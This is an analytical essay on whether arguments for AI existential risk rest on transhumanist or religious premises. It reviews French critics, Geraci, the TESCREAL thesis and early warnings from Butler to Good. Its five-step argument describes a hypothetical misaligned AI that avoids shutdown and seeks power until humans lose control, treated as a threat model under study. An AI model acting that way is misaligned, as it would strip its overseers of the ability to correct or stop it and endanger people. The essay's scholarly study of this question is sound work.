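# Do arguments for AI existential risk depend on transhumanist or religious premises?

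## The charge, the argument it targets and four kinds of dependence

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many critics, including several prominent French essayists, argue that the people who warn of this risk are restating transhumanism, or a religion of the end times, in technical language. If the critics are right, anyone who does not share those beliefs has little reason to take the warning seriously.

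Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Some transhumanists also expect a singularity, a predicted point at which technology, usually AI, begins to change the world faster than people can follow. To critics, this resembles an old story in which history is about to change abruptly and a being far above humans will bring either salvation or ruin. Critics often also point to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now. Some longtermists base their concern about extinction on the vast number of people who might otherwise live later.

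People who give the warning use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They call an AI "misaligned" if it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Misalignment can be minor, as when a chatbot flatters people instead of informing them. The warning concerns misaligned systems too powerful for anyone to correct afterwards.

### The argument in five steps

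Writers have put the case in many forms, and most of them come down to something like this:

1. People can build AI that outperforms humans at the work that confers power.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such an AI has the goals its makers intend.
3. For most goals an AI might have, avoiding shutdown and gaining power is useful.
4. An AI that sought power for this reason could succeed, and people would then lose control for good or die.
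5. That outcome would be bad enough to justify large efforts to prevent it.

In step 1, the work that confers power includes scientific research, engineering, commerce, persuasion and military planning. A superintelligence would excel at all of it, but step 1 requires less. An AI that planned better than every military staff would qualify even if it wrote poetry badly. Step 3 claims that the same means are useful for very different goals. For example, a system built to run a railway and one built to prove theorems would both stop working if someone switched them off, and both could do more with more computers.

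Steps 1 to 4 are claims of fact, mostly about the future, and step 5 is a value judgement. Nobody has to be certain of the factual steps. The risk along this route is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the four a one-in-two chance. The risk is then 1/16, or about 6 percent, which is a high risk for such an outcome. If the same person lowers step 2 to one in ten, the risk drops to a little over 1 percent. So a worldview can greatly affect the estimated risk without appearing in the argument as a premise, because raising the probability of a single step is enough.

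### Four ways to depend on a worldview

"The argument depends on transhumanism" could mean at least four things, and a critic may be right about one and wrong about another.

An argument depends *logically* on a premise if the conclusion no longer follows when the premise is deleted. None of the five steps mentions a duty to transcend biology, so deleting that duty leaves the list unchanged. But writers leave premises unstated, and the test must also cover any that a given writer needs to get from one step to the next. For example, the argument depends logically on transhumanist values if a writer defends step 5 by saying that extinction would prevent posthumans (beings descended from or made by humans, with far greater capacities) from existing, but not if the writer defends it by saying that eight billion people would die.

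*Evidential* dependence, which is harder to spot, occurs when the premise is a main reason for thinking some step probable. The test is how far the step's probability falls when the premise is set aside and all the other evidence is kept. Two people might both put step 1 at 90 percent. The first has watched AI systems improve and would still say 85 percent if the idea of a singularity turned out to be nonsense. The second believes that all of technological history is heading towards a singularity, and would say 10 percent without that belief. Only the second person's confidence in step 1 depends evidentially on the worldview.

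An argument depends *historically* on a premise if the people who first worked it out held that premise. The test is to use documents to identify the earliest writers who set out the steps and establish what else they believed at the time. Dependence is *institutional* if a field's money, staff or public attention now come from people who hold the premise. The test is to trace the grants, jobs and publicity and ask how much of the field would remain if those people withdrew.

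Logical and evidential dependence bear directly on whether to accept the conclusion. Historical and institutional dependence are facts about people, and a critic who cites them needs a further argument to show that they bear on the conclusion.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

Critics who skip that further argument commit the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, defines it as advocating a conclusion "based solely on origin". The philosopher Kevin Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s, when writers on scientific method used it for confusing a theory's history with its logical structure. Such reasoning is called a fallacy because a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether the believer is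 a priest or a convict, and whether the belief came from looking at the mat or from a blow to the head.

The institutional version of the mistake is called the circumstantial *ad hominem*, which means rejecting a position because its holder stands to gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their own factories pollute within the legal limits. The studies may be sound even though they are self-serving.

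Defenders of the AI warning can therefore answer anyone who merely points out that transhumanists thought of it first. But this answer has limited force, because the origin of a belief can be good evidence about whether it is true. If someone with good eyesight saw the cat from a few feet away in daylight, their belief that it was there is very likely true. Klement argues that this kind of reasoning supports beliefs much more easily than it refutes them. To show from its origin alone that a belief is probably false, a critic would have to show that the process behind it is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths. Wishful thinking is only unreliable, as is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and gets half of them right.

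Applied to AI, this means that the early writers' transhumanism could show the warning to be false only if transhumanists were reliably wrong about such things, which is unlikely. A critic can argue more modestly that once a source is discredited, belief in the claim should rest on the other evidence. That may leave even odds for a random yes-or-no question, but far lower odds for a startling claim such as the coming extinction of humanity. Someone who believed the claim only on the word of an unreliable group should then give up most of their confidence in it, while someone who has checked the steps of the argument has other grounds for judging it.

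Klement also describes arguments that use the fact that someone holds a belief as evidence that it is true. Someone who feels sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics, but cannot remember where she learned it, might reason that she most probably got it from a trustworthy report. People argue about AI in a similar way when they say that the worry must have some basis because so many serious researchers share it. It is fair to reply to that argument with another explanation of why they are worried. Klement observes that such replies can look almost exactly like textbook cases of the genetic fallacy and still be good reasoning.

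Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue for AI existential risk, agrees with the critics that a belief's origins can bear on its reliability. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he calls the supposed fallacy a strange idea at first sight, since it is hard to see what would determine a belief's reliability if its causes do not. He notes that people trust a chess computer's move because they understand the program that searches for it, even though they cannot evaluate all the positions themselves.

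### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

A small literature in philosophy deals with the taunt "you just believe that because...". Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) begins with a harmless case, in which he believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. The problem arises when the cause of a belief does not justify it.

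The political philosopher G. A. Cohen found one in his own past. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard students tended to reject it. The distinction is between statements true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

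Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor of this sort an irrelevant influence, meaning that it has influenced a belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. Every belief has such influences, so they cannot all be reasons for doubt. To separate the harmful ones from the harmless, she imagines an experiment in which participants watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data overwhelming and goes home convinced. An email then tells the participant that half the group saw hidden cues in the video that pushed them towards one reading of the data, that all of them came to believe what the cues suggested, and that the experimenters will not disclose who they were.

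The participant cannot reasonably reply, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I was in the other half." She has just learned that her judgement on this question has a 50 percent chance of being faulty, so she cannot use that judgement to show that it is sound. The experimenter could also, in principle, be influenced by hidden cues, but she has no evidence that she is and need not worry. Vavova generalises from this contrast to the Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something, she must revise her confidence accordingly, as far as she can. "Independent" means that neither the reason nor any answer to it may rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

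White is more sceptical about the whole problem. On Vavova's account of his view, irrelevant influences are troubling only because they point to something else, chiefly disagreement, so what ought to bother Cohen is that able people at Harvard think he is wrong. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed an entire population, there would be no dissenters, but citizens who found out would still have reason to doubt themselves. White also fears that people who had to establish their own reliability from independent premises before trusting their reasoning would end up trusting nothing. Vavova's rule avoids this because it requires revision only when there is a positive reason to suspect an error, not whenever an error is possible.

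By this standard, Cohen does have a problem. He thought the two schools were equally good, yet they produced opposite convictions, so the error could as easily be his. The problem would go away if he had a separate reason to trust Oxford more on this point, for example that students at Harvard were swayed by an unusually charismatic teacher.

The dispute over AI is similar in some ways. A researcher in Berkeley and an essayist in Paris may each live among people who agree with them, and each may suspect that they would think the opposite if they had swapped cities at twenty. Vavova's rule applies to both, so neither can dismiss the suspicion by reciting the five steps or the case against them. The researcher's side also faces a more specific worry. If the people who looked for evidence about AI risk mostly shared one outlook, they may have looked harder for one kind of evidence. In that case,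 even an outsider who checks their work carefully will be checking a one-sided selection.

How much to revise a belief after learning where it came from depends on the details, and often nobody can say. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning a belief's origin causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the believer then has a practical reason to address the worry. For an argument in five steps, the obvious way to do that is to recheck the steps.

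### A worked example: the Moon and the tides

The claim that the Moon causes the tides is a convenient example for trying out all four tests, because it is true and astrologers taught it for centuries.

Historically, the theory that the Moon causes the tides depended considerably on astrology. Greek observers had connected the tides with the Moon by about 325 BC, but nobody knew how the connection worked, and astrologers took a special interest in it. Ptolemy cited the Moon's influence on the tides as evidence for astrology. Abu Ma'shar, a ninth-century astrologer in Baghdad, taught that the Moon caused ebb and flood, and European scholars later drew on Latin translations of such works. In 1609 the astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote that the Moon's attraction reaches the Earth and pulls up its waters. Kepler was also an astrologer. He called astrology the foolish daughter of astronomy, but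 according to the University of Arizona's *Kepler's Astrology*, he was criticizing popular almanac-makers and regarded astrology done properly as a testimony of God's works. The dependence was not total, since the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin had argued for the Moon's attraction a year before Kepler.

The dependence was also institutional. Kepler was imperial mathematician, and a biographical account from the University of St Andrews describes his astrology as a welcome extra justification for the post. At least 800 of his horoscopes survive among his manuscripts.

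The logical test gives different results for different versions of the theory that the Moon causes the tides. In Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, a speaker reports a recent tract by a churchman who held that the Moon draws up a heap of water beneath it as it crosses the sky. The sea also rises when the Moon is below the horizon, which the churchman explained by saying that the Moon can confer its power on the opposite sign of the zodiac. Without astrology, his theory no longer implies the day's second high tide. Isaac Newton's theory of 1687 explains both high tides without astrology. The Moon's pull weakens with the square of distance, so it is about 3 percent stronger on the near side of the Earth than at the centre and about 3 percent weaker on the far side. That difference produces two bulges of water, one facing the Moon and one facing away, and most coasts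 pass through both each day as the Earth turns.

The answer to the evidential test changed over time. In 1609 anyone who watched a harbour for long enough could confirm that the timing of high water followed the Moon. A student who believed in the connection only because astrologers taught it had good independent reason to doubt it, given their record, but a sailor who had logged the tides for a year did not. The proposed cause was the weak point, because hardly anything except a belief in celestial influences made it plausible that the Moon could move water across empty space. Galileo thought the idea smacked of the occult, according to PBS's *Galileo's Big Mistake*, and was amazed that a mind like Kepler's could accept it.

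Galileo had some legitimate objections, so he was not simply committing the genetic fallacy. Kepler had no mechanism to offer, and the *Dialogue* also contains a direct objection, that the Moon passes over the whole Mediterranean while the water rises noticeably only at its eastern end and at Venice. But Galileo's own theory was worse. He thought that the Earth's two motions made the sea slosh like water in a barge, which should have produced one high tide a day instead of two, and he attributed the mismatch to winds and the shape of coasts. Albert Einstein later suggested that a longing for mechanical proof of the Earth's motion had misled Galileo, which would mean that he too was swayed by something irrelevant to whether his theory was true. Once Newton had supplied the missing cause, people could find the lunar theory probable without believing in celestial influences, so its evidential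 dependence on astrology had ended, even though Kepler had cast horoscopes.

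## What the critics say

Critics of the AI warning often attack its origins and its truth at once, so it takes some work to separate the two kinds of objection. Galileo did the same with the lunar theory of the tides, complaining that it smacked of the occult and also giving physical objections. Many of the critics are writing mainly about the promise that AI will bring paradise, and extend their verdict to the warning in passing.

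### The French essayists

In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2017) challenges both the warnings and the promises made about the Singularity. The book's subtitle translates as "Should we fear artificial intelligence?" According to the online journal *La Vie des idées* (2018), he dispels the fear that AI will escape human control.

Ganascia traces the singularity to religion by comparing it with gnosis, a family of ancient beliefs in which the material world is a botched creation and knowledge frees the soul from it. In *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?*, Stanislas Deprez remarks that critics often call transhumanists gnostics but rarely explain why. Deprez compares two transhumanist ideas, the rejection of the body and the singularity, with the philosopher Hans Jonas's account of gnosis, and concludes that transhumanism resembles religion but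 is hard to class as gnosis. It may be closer to the teaching of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who expected a last age of the Spirit on earth.

Neither comparison fits someone who only fears AI, because both involve hope: people who reject the body hope to leave it, and people look forward to a last age of the Spirit. Someone who worries that AI will kill them is, if anything, attached to their body. The singularity is a harder case, because some people who give the warning do expect one. Ganascia treats the fear and the myth as one thing, which implies that the warning depends logically on the singularity. That would be true only if one of the five steps required a sudden break in history. Step 1 requires only that AI come to outperform humans at the work that confers power, at whatever speed.

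In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025), the Montreal researchers Leroux and Larivée build on Ganascia and add technical objections. They say that forecasters borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics to make science fiction look scientific. The forecasts rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but that doubling must eventually hit a physical limit. The predicted dates also keep changing. The novelist Vernor Vinge first gave 2023, then said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil moved his date from 2045 to 2030. Leroux and Larivée also argue that existing AI has no common sense outside its own field, citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 2019 view that a two-year-old easily surpasses neural networks.

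These objections are about evidence, and some have held up better than others. The changing dates are still a reason to distrust those particular forecasters. The objection about common sense is now weaker. Leroux and Larivée themselves report that the language model GPT-4 beat 90 percent of future lawyers on the American bar exam, and models have improved a great deal since. Bengio has become one of the best-known people warning about existential risk from AI.

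Leroux and Larivée's other main charge concerns motives. They describe industrialists who warn about AI while spending fortunes to build it as *pompiers pyromanes*, firefighters who start fires, a term they credit to Ganascia. They suggest that predicting a disaster helps these people look respectable if one comes. This is a claim of institutional dependence, and a fair reason to discount what companies say about their own products. But it doesn't apply to everyone they list, since the first person they mention, the physicist Stephen Hawking, wasn't selling AI.

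Leroux and Larivée's article also happens to illustrate how little a speaker's motives can settle about whether a claim is true. In 2022 the head of Nvidia said that Moore's law was over, and a few days later the head of Intel said that it still held. Leroux and Larivée observe that both men had commercial reasons for their claims, and ask whom to believe. But anyone with the chips can check by counting the transistors, without relying on either man's word.

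Two recent French books by journalists take the charge further into business and politics. The subtitle of Thibault Prévost's *Les Prophètes de l'IA* (2024) translates as "Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse", and that of *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), by Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, as "How the technofascists took power". Prévost's charge is directly about the warning, while Hadjadji and Tesquet's is more about who governs. Both charges are about institutions, and a company can profit from a warning that is true, as makers of smoke alarms do.

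The philosopher Olivier Rey criticises what transhumanism promises. His *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* (2020), a published talk from a Paris study day on transhumanism and the Bible, opens with a question about a "new gospel" that announces the posthuman, the cyborg and "the end of the human". In that gospel humans end by turning into something they prefer, whereas the warning about AI is that humans could end against their will. Institut Diderot's *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) likewise defines transhumanism by its hopes, and by a practical programme to steer public policy and research funding towards them. Someone can reject both the hopes and the programme and still accept steps 1 to 5, and if they then ask for AI research to slow down, they are opposing the programme.

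Éric Sadin's work is evidence against the theory that only transhumanists are alarmed about AI. He has written against Silicon Valley for a decade, and the subtitle of his 2018 book on AI calls it a radical antihumanism. He described generative AI to Libération (2025) as a major and very worrying turning point in the human condition. He expects such systems to take over more and more tasks, with no new sector of the economy to employ the people they displace, and he thinks translators, illustrators and composers are already in danger. This view is close to step 1, but Sadin does not go on to steps 2 to 4. He fears that people will hand over their faculties, rather than that a machine will seize power. Still, he evidently didn't need transhumanism to believe that AI could outdo people at much important work. Libération notes that some readers regard Sadin, too, as a prophet of doom.

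### Scholars of religion and technology

Among critics who offer a religious reading, the historian David Noble goes back furthest. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he traced Western engineering to medieval Christians who hoped that the useful arts would restore the perfection Adam had lost, and he presented AI as a late development in the same tradition. Noble's claim is about historical dependence. If he is right, engineers had religious motives, but those motives did not affect whether their machines worked.

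In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) lists three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expect people to copy their minds into machines and live forever. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that the ancient believers thought the end was near and that God had fixed its course in advance. Moravec and Kurzweil give evolution God's role. They also think the result will be good and that machines of transcendent intelligence will arrive along the way.

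The table below shows whether these features fit the five-step argument and, as a control, warnings about nuclear war. A feature that also fits the nuclear warnings can't be what makes the AI warning religious.

| Feature | Moravec and Kurzweil | The five-step AI warning | Warnings of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation from present bodily life | Yes: bodies limit the mind and then die | No: present life is what people stand to lose | No |
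| A heavenly new world | Yes: a paradise in cyberspace | No | No |
| Purified bodies | Yes: minds copied into machines | No | No |
| The end is near | Yes | Often added, but not one of the steps | Often added |
| A course fixed in advance | Yes | No: step 5 calls for prevention | No |
| The outcome is good | Yes | No: it is a disaster | No |
| A power far above humans | Yes | Yes, at least in the work that confers power | Only partly: the weapons are overwhelming, but people command them |

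All three elements of the 2008 list fit only the promise of salvation, as do the fixed course and the good outcome. Moravec rejected the warning, denying step 2 on commercial grounds. Geraci reports that Moravec thought "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it. Geraci also counts the computer scientist Bill Joy among the critics who find Apocalyptic AI dangerous to human life. Joy was one of the first well-known engineers to warn that intelligent machines might displace humanity.

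The last row gives the religious reading some support. Unlike the nuclear warning, the AI warning involves something that plans better than people do. Someone who grew up with stories about gods may find that easier to imagine, and so may believe it more readily than they should. That would be an irrelevant influence in Vavova's sense. Religious vocabulary adds to the suspicion. National Catholic Reporter describes the language that people in Silicon Valley use about AI as increasingly religious, and Elon Musk has said that in building it "we are summoning the demon". But people also talked about nuclear war as Armageddon, and the bombs were real. The evidence for the two warnings differs, since by 1945 everyone could see what one bomb did to a city, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

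Geraci claims less than some who cite him. He says robotics research "does not and cannot depend" on the religious promises, and he leaves open whether the predictions are accurate. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed these ideas before. He is concerned with public attention and money. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the books. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and his Singularity University, founded on a NASA site with funding from Google, drew more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places. This is good evidence of institutional dependence, but it concerns the religious promises rather than the arguments for existential risk.

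Geraci also contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and where a roboticist could say that robots have the Buddha-nature. If the warning, too, came out of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, it should be less widely accepted in countries without that tradition. The warm welcome for robots in his Japanese examples fits that prediction, but the examples are about industrial machines, not machines that might become more intelligent than people.

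The anthropologist Beth Singler did pay attention to fear in a 2019 article on existential hope and despair, which drew on fieldwork among transhumanists and people preoccupied with the singularity. One of her cases is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. The idea badly frightened some people who read about it online. The punishment plainly resembles hell, but the basilisk has little in common with the AI in the five steps, which does not judge anyone and is dangerous because people are in its way.

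Ruby Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about AI follow the pattern of millenarian stories, religious stories in which a catastrophe leads to a perfect age. Thelot describes six stages in these stories: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a saving intervention and utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI, and concludes from this that policymakers can give the warnings less weight and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they express.

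However, Thelot can fill the six stages only by combining the views of two groups who disagree. The flawed body and the prophecy of release from it come from the optimists, while the threat to survival comes from the pessimists, whose scenario, in Thelot's summary, ends when the AI destroys everyone. The pattern is also very loose. Thelot allows the saving intervention to be secular, such as scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth, so the fact that a story fits the pattern does not help us judge whether its danger is real.

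Thelot's passing reference to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse contains a better argument. Klement held that a belief's origin can discredit it by itself only if the process behind it is anti-reliable, and predicting the end of the world seems to be a strong candidate. But the list would contain only failures even if some predictors had been reliable, because nobody would have been around to add a correct prediction. Most of the predictions also came from religious traditions, so their failure is weak evidence about forecasts made by other means. It still seems reasonable to ask for more evidence from someone who predicts the end of humanity than from someone who predicts a recession.

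### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism; extropianism, its first organised form; singularitarianism, the expectation of a singularity; cosmism, which wants posthuman minds to spread through the universe; rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around the website LessWrong; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources; and longtermism. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics.

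*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, tries to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task. It attributes this goal to a set of values "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, says that the framework addresses the root causes of the AGI race rather than its consequences for society.

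Critics trace the newer movements back to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by controlling who has children. They also point to the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survive in the newer movements. Jaiswal mentions their quotations from prominent members, some members' support for the work of Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence, and a widespread preoccupation with IQ.

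Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects the paper's main findings on founders and funders. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on AI. Thiel, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who later co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, were early backers of the AI company DeepMind. Thiel and Musk also joined the group that pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

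The critics make a strong case for historical and institutional dependence, even if some of the links are weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. Torres's definition of a "TESCREAList" is also broad, since it includes anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI hold none of these views.

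In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres describes a secular religion in which people build their own heaven and AGI is the god. In this account, as AGI came closer, some believers began to fear that they would get a demon instead. Torres therefore assigns the same worldview to Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that very unlikely and wants AI built quickly.

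But if the same worldview is behind both a forecast of near-certain death and a forecast of abundance, it can't explain why Yudkowsky accepts steps 2 to 4 and Andreessen rejects them. It might still explain why both men accept step 1, and here its origins in eugenics could matter to the argument itself. Someone who thinks that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it always brings more power may find superintelligence plausible for a bad reason. To turn this into an evidential objection, a critic would have to show that step 1 becomes much less probable without the single scale. That is hard to do if step 1 is about particular kinds of work, such as military planning, rather than IQ.

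Torres comes closest to asserting logical dependence on step 5. The Truthdig article argues that reducing existential risk means, by definition, making a utopia of astronomical value more likely, and that for longtermists the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of future people were never born. This is a fair account of some longtermists. Torres quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people may die to prevent AGI and replied that with enough survivors to rebuild "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Yudkowsky is using the far future to decide how much to sacrifice to avoid the risk. But someone can think the risk is worth avoiding without considering the far future, as Torres grants in saying that eight billion deaths "would be bad, for sure".

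Gebru and Torres even provide their own version of step 2. They argue that engineers can test a system only against a defined job, so nobody can design adequate tests for one that is supposed to do everything. One of their examples is Galactica, an AI that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense during its public demonstration, which lasted three days. Gebru and Torres therefore conclude that people should build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose. They are mostly thinking of harms to people now, and their argument does not involve an AI seeking power. Still, it gives a reason, based on ordinary engineering practice, to doubt that anyone can make a general system safe.

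The science journalist Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), covers many of the same people and spends more time on whether their predictions could come true. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, calls their outlook an ideology of technological salvation and sees part of its appeal in the hope of transcending death and other limits. He objects to settling Mars on physical grounds, such as its near lack of air and excessive radiation, but these objections don't affect any of the five steps. He also doubts that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could keep increasing, and that exponential trends will last. If he is right, runaway improvement in AI is less likely, which lowers the estimate of anyone who reaches step 1 by that route.

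### Brennan's reply

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay by Ozy Brennan in the magazine *Asterisk*, is the best-known reply to Gebru and Torres. Brennan agrees that the movements share a background and that pointing this out helps outsiders. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on much that a medieval peasant would notice, such as choosing leaders by vote. Brennan lists four assumptions they share: human minds aren't special, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI is among the technologies that matter most, and intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

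Brennan complains that Torres rarely separates people's beliefs from the premises behind their conversations, and so treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may well accept the case for worrying about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan says this is not uncommon but gives no figures.

The distinction is enough to rebut the charge of logical dependence. The fourth assumption on Brennan's list, about spreading across the stars, is the most transhumanist, and it appears in none of the five steps. The second adds urgency, but the steps would still hold if change came slowly. The third is close to a restatement of step 1, and the first makes step 1 easier to believe. That leaves evidential dependence on a view about minds and machines, which Brennan doesn't examine. If nearly everyone in a community finds it obvious that minds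 aren't special, its members may not have looked hard for reasons to doubt step 1. Brennan similarly says that people in Silicon Valley who mostly talk to each other can easily miss their own controversial assumptions.

Brennan's distinction also does little to answer the historical and institutional claims, which are about who founded and funded what. Brennan replies that every social movement raises money and tries to win people over. That is true, but it leaves open how much of the field would survive without these donors. Brennan also devotes several paragraphs to Torres's own hostility to economic growth and technological progress, and asks what would happen to premature babies in a society that gave up controlling nature. That may be a good question for Torres, but it has no bearing on whether the TESCREAL thesis is true, just as Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing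 on whether AI is dangerous.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement with Torres about longtermism is factual. People who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI well before 2100, and hardly any say the chance is one in a billion but the future is so large that they must act anyway. Anyone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years will worry about it, Brennan writes, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

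Whether that is true depends on the probability of extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 6 percent risk amounts to about 500 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. At one in a billion, the figure is eight, and only the trillions of people who might live later could justify a large effort. Between these extremes, philosophy does make a difference, as Brennan's own example of climate change shows. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from a warming climate at 1 in 1,000. Brennan says that this should lead most people to give climate change somewhat more priority, and longtermists to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

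## The historical record

Torres and other critics trace the warning about AI existential risk to the transhumanists of the 1990s. Dated documents show that most of the five steps in the argument are much older.

### Four early warnings

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler headed "Darwin among the Machines". Butler was an English sheep farmer who had emigrated after deciding not to become a clergyman, and he had recently read Darwin. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals, with people feeding and improving them, so humans would eventually become "the inferior race". He expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and probably to treat them well, rather than drive them extinct. He still ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, though it is hard to tell how far he was joking.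 In 1872 he reworked the idea for *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines.

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. On BBC radio the same year, he mentioned that people might keep such machines in their place by cutting the power at strategic moments, but he didn't consider whether a machine would try to stop them. Turing was an atheist, and he told his Manchester audience that building thinking machines would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo's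 day.

Neither Butler nor Turing explained why the machines would do anything their makers hadn't wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, gave a reason in the journal *Science* in 1960. He described a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Wiener argued that a machine could likewise learn war by playing war games, and would then pursue whatever its programmers had defined as victory, even if nobody on their own side survived. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, he wrote, people had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

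Samuel replied in *Science* a few months later that machines have no will and that nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. This doesn't really answer Wiener, because his machine does exactly what people tell it to do. Samuel also granted that a machine might derive subsidiary intentions from those its programmer gave it. This is close to step 3, the claim that avoiding shutdown and gaining power are useful for most goals, but he saw nothing alarming in it.

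The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. His 1965 article on the "ultraintelligent machine" introduced the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good barely developed this proviso. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the passage in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) but stops just before the proviso. Good favoured building the machine, and his article opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on doing so early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

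| | 1. AI outperforms people at work that confers power | 2. Nobody can reliably give it the intended goals | 3. Power is useful for most goals | 4. People lose control for good or die | 5. Worth large efforts to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes, over ages | No | No | Loss of control, perhaps a comfortable one | Yes, possibly in jest |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | No | No | Loss of control | No |
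| Wiener, 1960 | For some tasks, such as planning a war | Yes | No | Mass death, but from a machine following its orders | Yes |
| Good, 1965 | Yes | Only as a proviso | No | Only implied | No, he wanted it built soon |

None of the four stated step 3. The other steps were all in print by 1965, but none of the four combined them into one argument.

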